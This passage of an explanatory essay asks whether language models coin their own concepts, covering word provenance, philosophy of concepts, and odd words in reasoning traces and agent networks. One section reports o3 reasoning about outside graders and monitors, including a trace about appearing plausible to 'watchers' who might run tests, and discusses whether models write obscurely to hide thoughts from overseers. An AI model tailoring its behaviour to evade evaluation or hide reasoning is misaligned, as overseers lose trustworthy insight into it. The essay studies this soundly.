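# Can language models invent their own concepts? How to test where a model's words come from and what they mean

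## What the claim says, and where a model's words can come from

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of human writing to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of what they write uses ordinary words in ordinary ways. But occasionally a model produces a word that nobody seems to have given it, such as a name for something in its own processing, an odd term in its working notes, or a catchphrase that several copies pick up from one another. Such a word may be a sign that the model has formed a concept of its own, but it may also come from the prompt, the training text, or chance.

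"Concept" here means a way of grouping cases that a system can apply to new cases and use in reasoning or action, whether or not the system has a word for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term similarly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. For them, a concept is a reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and need not have a natural human description.

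Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, told several models to make a thousand numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?". The prompt added, "Invent vocabulary for what you find, if anything." Among other words, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all wrote "shimmer", which was not in the prompt.

"Shimmer" is an old English word for a faint, wavering light, so anything new would have to be in its meaning. For the word to express a new concept, the model would have to use it consistently for one kind of event, other than wavering light or the usual English metaphor based on it. The model would also have to arrive at this grouping without getting it from people. Counting "shimmers" cannot establish any of this. Dadfar's counts pool the word with "flicker", "glimmer" and "waver", which makes sense only if all four keep roughly their dictionary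 meanings.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

To say that a model has invented a concept can mean any of the following:

- The word form is new.
- The word has a stable meaning.
- That meaning differs from the dictionary's.
- People did not supply the underlying concept.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Language models can easily produce new word forms. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, collected words that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote but that did not appear in its training text, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". The model formed 96% of its new words correctly, but it was much less reliable at giving them a sensible meaning. In one passage the prompt contained "torero", Spanish for a bullfighter, and GPT-2 went on to write "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", whose meaning changed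 within the text. At first these creatures wear costumes and dodge horns, but by the end the tornro is a breed of dog, hard to train, with kennels in Texas.

A coined word can also be used consistently and still mean the same as an existing human word. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) took recent Korean coinages that a model could not define and rebuilt the setting in which each arose: an online community, a description of the thing to be named, and a reason to tell outsiders about it. Four copies of one model then talked over twelve episodes, with no instruction to coin anything. Afterwards the experimenters asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged. In every simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, at least two copies gave the same name, and in 47.4% of simulations that name matched the one Korean speakers had coined. The number of simulations was small (nine out of nineteen would give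 that figure), but the result shows that a group of models can settle on a name without being asked to, in this case for a concept that the description had already given them.

The word "lack" is the best example of a model using a word in a sense that isn't in the dictionary. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's small model Gemma an invented word by training it on single-sentence answers, then asked it for synonyms. One was "lack". When they asked a Gemma without this training for "a lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the invented word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English dictionary defines "lack" as "brief", but both models act as if it had that sense. Brevity is an ordinary human concept,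 and the researchers had chosen it.

The last claim can be true even when no word is involved. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal numbers for patterns that lie behind its plans, and kept those that carried information absent from human games and that another program could learn from. They then showed example positions to four leading grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most chess players would continue on the king's side of the board with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the queen's side. Schut and colleagues add that many of these concepts combine known chess ideas in ways that break with the usual principles, so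 the novelty may lie in the combination, though nobody supplied that combination to AlphaZero. A language model is a much harder case, because people wrote nearly everything it learns from.

### Tokens, activations and features

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a single token for "hack" but assembles "quack" from "qu" and "ack". A model can therefore write a word that was not in its training data by joining existing tokens in a new order.

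Every token has an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that the model learns in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers at each position in the text. If $h_\ell$ is that list after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

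The attention term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ brings in information from other positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the list of numbers after that information is added. The term $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information gathered at one position. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

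Researchers look in the activations for features, which are patterns that stand for something. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction $\phi$, a list of $d$ numbers, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Steering means adding a multiple of $\phi$ while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha\phi$. This should push the output towards whatever the feature stands for. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, Dadfar found "shimmer" and related words only under this kind of steering.

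Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature of a concept only if its strength predicts the concept and changing it changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. Single directions pass this test for many concepts, though there are well-documented exceptions. Models also seem to have far more features than dimensions, so one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A model can use a feature that has no word attached to it, as AlphaZero does. Conversely, the word "cerebroflux", which a smaller Llama model wrote in Dadfar's experiment, may be two fragments side by side with no feature of its own.

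### The stages of training

Training sets all these numbers in stages, and most companies say little about what goes into each. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions of their models for the whole process. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. It then trains on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, in a stage called midtraining, and after that on long documents.

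Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet had its main training in answering questions, following instructions or reasoning at length. It gets that training through fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers; through comparisons of better and worse answers; and through reinforcement learning (RL). RL rewards outcomes, such as a correct final answer, and does not prescribe the wording.

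The distinction between a base model and one trained further is blurred. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, in midtraining. A word that already appears in a base model's output may therefore come from text written by another model rather than from ordinary human writing.

### Where a word can come from

A word in a model's output can come from pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, RL, the current prompt, earlier turns, other agents' text, or a chance draw that the model then keeps copying. The provenance of a word or usage is the point at which it entered.

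Pretraining is the largest of these sources and the easiest to underrate. "Vegetative electron microscopy" looks like a model's invention, but *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had merged text from adjacent columns. The phrase reappeared decades later in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a dot. GPT-3 completed passages from the original papers with the phrase and GPT-2 did not, which helped narrow down the source of the phrase to, most likely, CommonCrawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

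GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both reproduce "vegetative electron microscopy", so different companies' models can share even a very odd phrase if their training text overlaps. This weakens one of Dadfar's arguments. Dadfar reasons that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have different training data, so their agreement on words like "shimmer" is hard to explain as retrieval from that data.

A word that is not in the prompt may still be in the training data, and intuition is a poor guide to what the data contain. McCoy and colleagues made a list of 1,339 nonsense words like "wug", of the kind psychologists invent for experiments with children. All of them were in GPT-2's training text, because it included a list of all possible three-letter strings. For fully open models, the search system in *OLMoTrace* (2025) can match a model's output word for word against all its training data, from pretraining to the last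 stage, within seconds. A match shows that the data contain the string. Without a match, the model cannot have copied that exact string, but the data may still express the idea in other words.

Later training can turn a common word into a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins. During RL for an optional "Nerdy" personality, a reward meant to encourage playfulness had also favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then appeared without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. Although nobody had asked for goblins, training fully explains the habit without any new concept.

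The prompt can impose a word by containing it, by asking for it, or by making it the expected answer. The last is hard to spot because the prompt may not list the word, as in two of Dadfar's tests. In one, Dadfar kept the numbered format but changed the subject to a forest at dawn. The final words were "canopy", "moss" and "dew", and no self-descriptive terms appeared. In the other, the prompt described the model as "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority", and 91% of the final words were mechanical ones such as "process", compared with none under a neutral prompt.

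Anything already in the conversation works like a prompt too, whoever wrote it. The abbreviation "LHAW" was absent from GPT-2's training data, but the model once correctly produced the plural "LHAWs" after "LHAW" appeared in its context. Agents that read one another's messages can pass a word along in the same way, so twenty agents using a term are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.

The software draws each token at random from the likelier candidates, so an improbable word will sometimes come up by chance. The word then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes it likelier to come up again. The tornros probably multiplied this way. In extreme cases, the model gets stuck in a loop. Dadfar dropped nine of fifty runs from one comparison because repetition had inflated their word counts.

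Most real cases involve several sources. The model almost certainly learned the word "shimmer" in pretraining, and it produced a name because the prompt required one. This leaves open whether the model gave the word a use of its own.

### What depends on the answer

People who oversee AI systems read reasoning traces to see what a model is about to do, and they ask models to report on themselves. If they dismiss a strange word as a verbal tic, they may miss a term that affects the model's behavior, as "lack" affects the length of an answer. They may also take the word at face value and credit the model with an inner state when the prompt almost dictated the report.

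Familiar words can also mislead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label can lead people to assume that the network's notion of sentiment matches theirs, when it probably differs in systematic ways. The word "shimmer" can lead them to make the same assumption about what goes on inside a chatbot.

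We also can't simply ask the model and believe its answer, because Barez and colleagues find mixed evidence that models know themselves. Models can sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have inserted into their activations. But in another experiment, they judged the setting that controls the randomness of their own output no better than they judged the same setting in other models.

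## Philosophical arguments about having a concept of one's own

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and their answers affect what a word like "shimmer" could show about a model. Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe three main views in their encyclopedia survey *Concepts*. Concepts may be abilities, representations inside the thinker, or abstract objects (roughly, the meanings of words) that exist whether or not anyone grasps them. If they are abstract objects, nobody strictly invents a concept, and a model could at most be the first to grasp one. The other two views lead to different tests. Some philosophers add that a thinker can have concepts only if it belongs to a community whose members correct one another's use of words.

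### Abilities, representations and rules

If a concept is an ability, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw the right inferences about them. This view is the easiest to apply to a language model because only performance counts. A model that wrote "shimmer" would have a matching concept if it applied the word to some episodes of its processing but not others, and drew conclusions from the difference, such as which of its answers would change on a second attempt.

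Drawing conclusions with a concept matters as much as sorting things with it. A thermometer responds differently to different temperatures without drawing any conclusions, and the philosopher Robert Brandom holds that representations in animals do little more than that. Margolis and Laurence disagree, citing research on birds that hide food. The birds fetch perishable items first, and those that have stolen from other birds move their own food if another bird saw them hide it. They do this without words, which suggests that concepts do not depend on language.

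If a concept is a representation, something inside the model has to stand for the thing in question, and the right behaviour alone is not enough. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out two conditions on which most theories agree: a pattern of activations must track the thing and affect what the model does. These conditions closely resemble Barez and colleagues' test for a feature. It must also be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain follows the sight of a fly and, occasionally, of a bee. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. The usual solution is to say that the state has the function of detecting flies, because evolution selected it for that. Training can play the same role for a language model, since it keeps the patterns that improve the output.

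Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply these ideas to a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. If training selected the feature for tracking the bridge, the model misapplied the concept in this answer.

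The selection requirement poses a problem for words coined in conversation. A chatbot's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while it talks, so training cannot have selected any pattern to track what a newly coined word like "cerebroflux" names. Either the word gets its content from features that training did select, in which case it may be a new label for an old concept, or no use of it can be incorrect.

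Millière and Buckner describe a related puzzle about names. One view is that a model's words have meaning because they descend from human uses in the training text, much as people today can refer to Aristotle through a long chain of earlier speakers. But models can also name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn in typed characters, and no human has used those names for those things. Some philosophers respond by attributing intentions to models, because they find this the most practical way to explain the models' behaviour. Others suggest that models have a simpler capacity to have a particular object in mind.

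The most demanding view of concepts comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies to language models. On this view, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge and correct you, so a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition. Fenoglio argues that in conversations with a model, people do all the correcting and bear all the responsibility, so the model has no standing in the practice, however capable it becomes. Fenoglio adds that even conventions that emerge among several models are only stable patterns until people treat them as norms.

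Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural evidence could satisfy this criterion, so it can't help anyone decide whether "shimmer" is a better candidate for a concept than "tornro". A weaker version can help with that decision. Beckmann and Queloz note that some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess how a system applies a concept, and models plausibly meet that condition. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that start without language and develop signals while working on a shared task. The task's reward determines whether a signal worked, whatever the agents' internal states are like. A test of meaning needs only a standard that separates right uses from wrong ones, and the reward provides one, though it may not make the agents responsible for what they signal.

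### The diary and the sign "S"

Wittgenstein's private language argument is about a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could learn the words or check whether they are used correctly. A secret code is not private in this sense, because other people could crack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* covers the argument in detail and describes every reading of it as controversial.

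In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a certain sensation and writing "S" whenever it occurs. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The diarist cannot define "S" in words, because then other people could learn it. The only option is to concentrate on the sensation while writing the sign.
2. This act has to settle which later uses of "S" will be correct. Otherwise it is just a mark made during a sensation.
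3. When the diarist writes "S" again, it could mean "the sensation I am having now". But then the entry cannot be false, because whatever the diarist feels is what "S" means.
4. It could instead mean "the sensation I named before". But this assumes that the first entry gave "S" a meaning, and the diarist has only a present impression to go on.
5. So nothing separates using "S" correctly from seeming to. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", which means that we can't talk about correctness here at all.

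The problem in the fourth step is that there may have been nothing definite for the diarist to remember. Readers often take the step to be about bad memory, but a fallible memory can still be a memory of something definite. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

A few sections later, Wittgenstein gives the diarist a manometer, an instrument that measures blood pressure. Suppose it shows a rise whenever the diarist writes "S". The sign now has a use, and the diarist can be wrong. But its meaning is public, since "S" could mean "blood pressure rising", and it no longer matters whether the sensation was the same each time.

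In *Five Private Language Arguments*, Law (2004) distinguishes five readings of the argument in section 258 and finds none convincing. The most popular reading assumes that people can follow a rule only if they have a usable way to check whether they have followed it. Law thinks this is false. If he is right, "S" might have a correct use that nobody can verify. But anyone who wants to find out whether "S" means something would still need a way to check.

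### Whether a model's states are private

The argument doesn't show that a language model can't name its own states. By definition, no one else can access the diarist's sensations, but a model's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, which researchers can record. They can also repeat a run with the same text and random choices, and compare the activations each time the model writes "shimmer". These measurements can serve the same purpose as the manometer readings.

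The model also has a definite earlier event to match, which the diarist may lack. When it writes "shimmer" a second time, its attention layers can draw on numbers computed around the first occurrence. But it may not use them for this purpose. It may just repeat a word that is already on the page, and then the earlier "shimmer" confirms the later one no better than a second copy of a newspaper confirms what the first copy says.

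In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) compare two reports that models gave about themselves. In the first, a model described the process behind its own "creative" writing, which they don't count as introspection. In the second, a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, which they accept as a minimal case of introspection. Outsiders can check the second report because they know the setting. But a model may not need any special inner access to report its temperature correctly. The models in Barez and colleagues' survey judged other models' temperature at least as well as their own, so they may have inferred it from the text alone. "Temperature" then has a public meaning, as "S" does once the diarist has a manometer.

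Seeing all of a model's activations doesn't settle what a word means. Saul Kripke pointed out in his book on Wittgenstein that any finite list of sums fits countless rules besides ordinary addition. Similarly, many different patterns in the activations will fit the first fifty uses of "shimmer". Researchers must choose one and test whether it predicts the next fifty. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal measurements are too fragile to support such conclusions without behavioural evidence.

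Someone might also say that "shimmer" names a feeling separate from anything researchers could measure or observe. In that case the private language argument applies in full, and the model is in the same position as the diarist.

### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that even people can learn new basic concepts. As Margolis and Laurence present his argument, he starts from the idea that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. Someone learning the concept "green" would have to test the hypothesis "this applies to green things", which already contains the concept. In 1981 Fodor accepted that people can assemble complex concepts from simpler ones, but argued that most single-word concepts have no simpler parts, so nearly all of them must be innate.

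Few philosophers accepted this. In 2008 Fodor changed position and argued that people learn no concepts, not even complex ones, but mostly acquire them through biological processes that involve no reasoning. Margolis and Laurence object that people get the concept of purgatory from books and sermons, and can do so only if they understand them.

Pretraining resembles the kind of process that Fodor described in 2008. It typically starts from random numbers and adjusts them slightly after each batch of predictions. The model ends up with a feature for bridges without ever having to frame a hypothesis about them. Fodor might have refused to call this learning, but the feature is still new. His original argument has more force after training, because the model can then use only what its fixed weights compute.

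The best-known reply to Fodor comes from the psychologist Susan Carey. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes bootstrapping, a process by which learners create concepts they could not express before. They start with placeholders, which are symbols whose relations to one another they learn before they know what the symbols mean. Children first recite "one, two, three, four" like a nursery rhyme. Then they connect the first few words with small groups of objects, and eventually notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before it. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, Carey gives the example of physics students, who learn how force, mass and acceleration relate to one another before they can define any of them in terms they already have.

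Carey (2014) argues that bootstrapping answers Fodor's challenge to show how learning could increase what a mind can express. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn new basic concepts, but they think that bootstrapping is several processes and that other kinds of learning can also produce such concepts.

A word coined by a model could also begin as a placeholder. The model might write a name in its working notes before the name has a settled use, then rely on it in later steps until the use becomes consistent. Researchers therefore shouldn't dismiss a word just because its first few uses are inconsistent. But the tornros in GPT-2's text show that a word can also pick up one association after another without ever gaining a consistent use. Neologism learning, in which researchers train the embedding of a new word on examples, is a clearer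 case of a symbol that gains content after its introduction, although people choose the examples.

### Recombining ideas and transforming a conceptual space

Even if a model forms a new concept, the concept may be new only in a modest sense. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and exploring or transforming a "conceptual space", the range of ideas that a way of thinking allows. Transforming it means changing one of its basic rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of Boden's examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who had thought of carbon molecules as open chains. The idea that a chain could close into a ring explained the structure of benzene and opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas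 that are new in history.

A compound like "cerebroflux" can show combination at most. To show transformation, researchers would have to find a new ability in the model, such as sorting cases it used to confuse, and show that this ability depends on the new concept.

Training does sometimes produce changes that look more like transformation. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a model seems only to memorize its examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal workings usually become simpler as well. A model can change in this way without producing any new word.

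### Whether humans and machines have different concepts

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people, others only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ. One of their examples comes from the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised experts and may have relied on a pattern that people still haven't identified.

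Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people and machines need new words to communicate, some for human concepts that machines should learn and others for machine concepts that people should learn. The words should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might serve the same purpose, but argue that it would be awkward to use and harder to combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

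The weak point is the premise that models' concepts differ from ours, which they assume without trying to prove. Their clearest examples are game-playing programs, which do not learn from human writing as language models do. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* does answer the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts automatically. It points out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that superhuman systems will do things that people do not yet know how to do. Both are good reasons to expect some differences, but neither shows that a given word stands for a concept that differs from ours.

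*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also gives direct evidence of similarity. It reports experiments on thousands of concepts for everyday objects, and finds that learning to predict text is enough to produce human-like representations of them. If this holds more widely, an odd word from a language model will usually stand for a familiar concept. But we should expect the most agreement on everyday objects, because people write about them all the time. People write far less about what happens between the layers of a transformer, so the premise is more plausible for terms a model uses to describe itself than for words like "apple" or "hammer".

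Unusual vocabulary is weak evidence of unusual concepts, even among people. The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the Hopi, a Native American people, think about time differently from Europeans because they talk about it differently. Margolis and Laurence call this reasoning circular, since Whorf had no direct evidence of how the Hopi think. The Hopi also keep time with sundials and calendar strings, and they mention days and phases of the moon more often than Whorf's clumsy translations suggest. Inferring an alien concept from the word "shimmer" alone is the same mistake.

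### Washoe and the water bird

Researchers have argued before about what an unexpected phrase from a non-human shows. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in the first few years. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a name for it.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace later suggested a simpler reading, in which Washoe may have signed "water" for the water and then "bird" for the bird. The anecdote fits both readings. To choose between them, someone would have had to check whether Washoe also signed "water bird" for a swan on dry land, and whether a sparrow next to a pond got the same two signs.

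Terrace had also worked with a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, hoping he would learn language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Terrace went through the videos and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, often by cueing the response they expected. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, with no grammatical structure. After Terrace published these results, funding for ape language research collapsed.

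Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use this history to criticize research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. They argue that this research relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results don't justify. They want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and under what circumstances, and to test more mundane explanations.

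The same advice applies to coined words. Nim signed only when somebody interacted with him, and the models that Summerfield and colleagues discuss produce nothing without input, so in both cases the experimenter may supply part of the result. Dadfar's instruction to "invent vocabulary" is a far more obvious cue than anything Nim's trainers did. But while researchers could not repeat Washoe's first sight of a swan, they can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point, with and without the cue, and count how often the word appears.

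## Unrequested vocabulary in reasoning traces and groups of agents

Dadfar's prompt told models to invent vocabulary, but models also produce odd words without being asked. Most known examples come from the reasoning traces of models trained with RL, or from the messages of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools and some form of memory. The prompt is a less likely source of these words, but training and copying could still account for most of them. Their meaning is also hard to determine because they did not come from an experiment designed to test it.

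### "Watchers", "Redwood" and "marinade"

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared successive versions of the reasoning model o3, saved during RL and before safety training. They looked in five test scenarios for reasoning about graders and monitors that were not part of the scenario's story. Early versions rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later versions used these words more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model from outside. Noticing this took extensive manual review.

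The growth in frequency is expected, because o3 reasoned about graders and oversight more and more over the same training, which would have made any word for a grader more common. The words may also predate RL, since a base model may already use a word that RL then makes frequent, as with "wait".

The change in what the words refer to is more interesting, but it is smaller than it sounds. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace that reads, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." Here "watchers" has its ordinary meaning of people who watch. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" depart further from normal usage, because neither normally means an overseer. Even so, the idea of an examiner who sees your work but isn't part of the exam question is entirely human.

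"Redwood" is a better candidate for a new sense. Redwood Research studies AI safety, and METR, an independent evaluator, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed tests to Redwood that someone else had made. OpenAI found the word used for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and in the five scenarios it was more common than "OpenAI". The model may have turned the name into a general term, as British people did with "hoover", or it may just be wrong about who wrote the test. To tell these apart, researchers could state in the prompt that another organization made the test and see whether the model still calls it "Redwood".

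No one has been able to work out what some of o3's other words mean. In one passage quoted in a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, the model writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another, it repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" at similar length.

These words are very common in o3's traces. According to 1a3orn, o3 writes "marinade" 8,344 times as often on science questions as people do in ordinary text. If people use the word once in a million words, o3 uses it about once every 120 words. On tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the ratio is 6,943. Since the two rates are close, "marinade" probably has little to do with the subject. It could still mark a stage in the reasoning, such as being stuck, and researchers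 could test this by checking whether the word predicts a change of approach.

Other companies' models also produce reasoning that is hard to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model's reasoning as denser than its predecessors', with jargon, telegraphic writing and, rarely, almost completely illegible passages. But jargon is usually vocabulary that specialists already share, and the summary of findings doesn't say that the model invented any. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models' successors clearer, although this may refer only to what the models write to users.

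### Shorthand, habit or breakdown

The most exciting explanation is that the model has developed a shorthand. A word begins with a slightly unusual sense, the sense moves further from the dictionary, and eventually a short word stands for something that would take a sentence to explain. RL would favour such a word if it helped the model reach correct answers. 1a3orn derives two predictions from this. Removing the words should hurt performance a great deal, and their frequencies should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as those of human languages do. Under this law, the frequency $f$ of the word with rank $r$ is roughly

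$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The second prediction is a weak test, because even random typing produces a similar curve if the space bar counts as one of the keys.

Compression doesn't require new concepts. People taking notes, for example, leave out articles and pronouns. Compression would explain telegraphic writing like that in the Anthropic card, but not why a model would write "disclaim" ten times in a row, since repetition makes the text longer.

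A reader of 1a3orn's post suggested a subtler kind of compression, in which the choice between "a firm plan" and "a robust plan" carries information that people don't notice. 1a3orn replied that the two words already differ in meaning, so a model that wants to say a plan is robust can write "robust", and it has little reason to build a second code on top of the words' ordinary meanings.

The words might also be a habit with no function. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. A common form of RL then makes every token in the three successful attempts a little more likely, including any that contributed nothing. If the model happened to write "marinade" after a good piece of reasoning, it becomes more likely to do so again. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then always wears them for important games.

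There is some evidence that this happens. In a comment on the post, Schoen quotes Meta's report on a coding model called CWM, which says that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer early in RL, but can increase later when some attempts containing it succeed. Reward also led OpenAI's later models to mention goblins, but in that case the reward itself favoured answers containing the word, which an accidental habit doesn't require.

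A language could also drift for no reason, as the speech of an isolated island does over centuries. If so, training a model to write normally should not reduce its performance. DeepSeek's R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning, and rewarding it for staying in one language slightly reduced its performance, so the mixing may have been useful. But switching between Chinese and English is quite different from writing "marinade" in a physics problem, and performance may have fallen because the extra reward competed with the original one.

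Finally, the odd passages may be breakdowns. Two habits that normally work well may conflict on an unusual question, and since a model can only act by writing tokens, the conflict shows up in the text. If so, odd words should appear mostly in response to unusual questions, and shouldn't become much more common over training.

1a3orn suggests that a long run of filler may help a model escape an unproductive line of thought. In the o3 trace with the repeated "vantage", the filler is followed by "Ok I'm going insane", a reminder to step back, and a return to the question in readable English. If the suggestion is right, the odd words should come in large blocks, and models with tools should produce fewer of them, because using a tool also interrupts the reasoning.

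o3 uses "marinade" slightly more often in science questions, where it has little to hide. This is evidence against the common worry that models write strangely to hide their thoughts from overseers. 1a3orn also sees no obvious way for a model to develop such a motive unless developers train it on the contents of its reasoning.

Several of these explanations may be true of the same word at different times. A word could first appear by accident, persist because it interrupts bad reasoning, and later acquire a real use. It would be a candidate for expressing a concept only in that last stage.

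### Removing the illegible passages

In 2025 the researcher Arun Jose removed the illegible passages from models' reasoning and found that the models answered less accurately, so the passages were contributing something. One possible explanation is that words like "marinade" mean something to the model, but there are at least three others.

Removing words from a trace may confuse the model, because it has learned to continue reasoning of the kind it normally writes and the shortened text is unfamiliar. Jose raised this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post while still editing the paper, and said this effect is hard to separate from any real contribution of the removed words.

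The model also has less time to compute. Each token it writes requires another pass through all of its layers, and it can do useful work in those passes whatever the token is. Jose favoured an explanation like this, in which the odd words are not part of the reasoning but still help a little by giving the model more passes. On this view, writing dots instead of the odd words might help just as much.

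An illegible passage may also contain legible information, such as the result of a calculation, and deleting the passage deletes that too. So we can't learn which words in a passage mattered by removing the whole passage.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with better controls. They could replace each passage with the same number of dots or random words, to see how much of the loss comes from having fewer tokens. They could rewrite it in plain English, to see whether the content matters without the odd vocabulary. And they could swap two words that the model uses equally often, such as "vantage" and "marinade" if their frequencies match. The altered text would be about as familiar to the model as the original, but accuracy should fall if the words differ in meaning. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably wasn't using any difference between them.

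### The drifting words of MoltBook

In a group of agents, one agent's word can be taken up by others, so researchers can ask whether the group gives it a stable meaning. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network whose roughly 170,000 registered members are all AI agents. They compared eight weeks of posts, the network's whole history at the time, with posts from two human communities, Reddit and the Taiwanese bulletin board PTT. They divided the Reddit posts into eight-week periods too, and PTT's 19 years of posts into months.

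Their method relies on the idea that words with similar meanings appear among similar neighbours. They used Word2Vec, an older and much simpler system than a language model, to give each word a list of 100 numbers based on the words around it. Separate runs of Word2Vec produce lists that can't be compared, so Lin and colleagues first trained it on all of a community's posts together. Then, for each week, they started from this common version and trained it further on that week's posts alone. If $v_t$ is a word's list in week $t$, its semantic drift is

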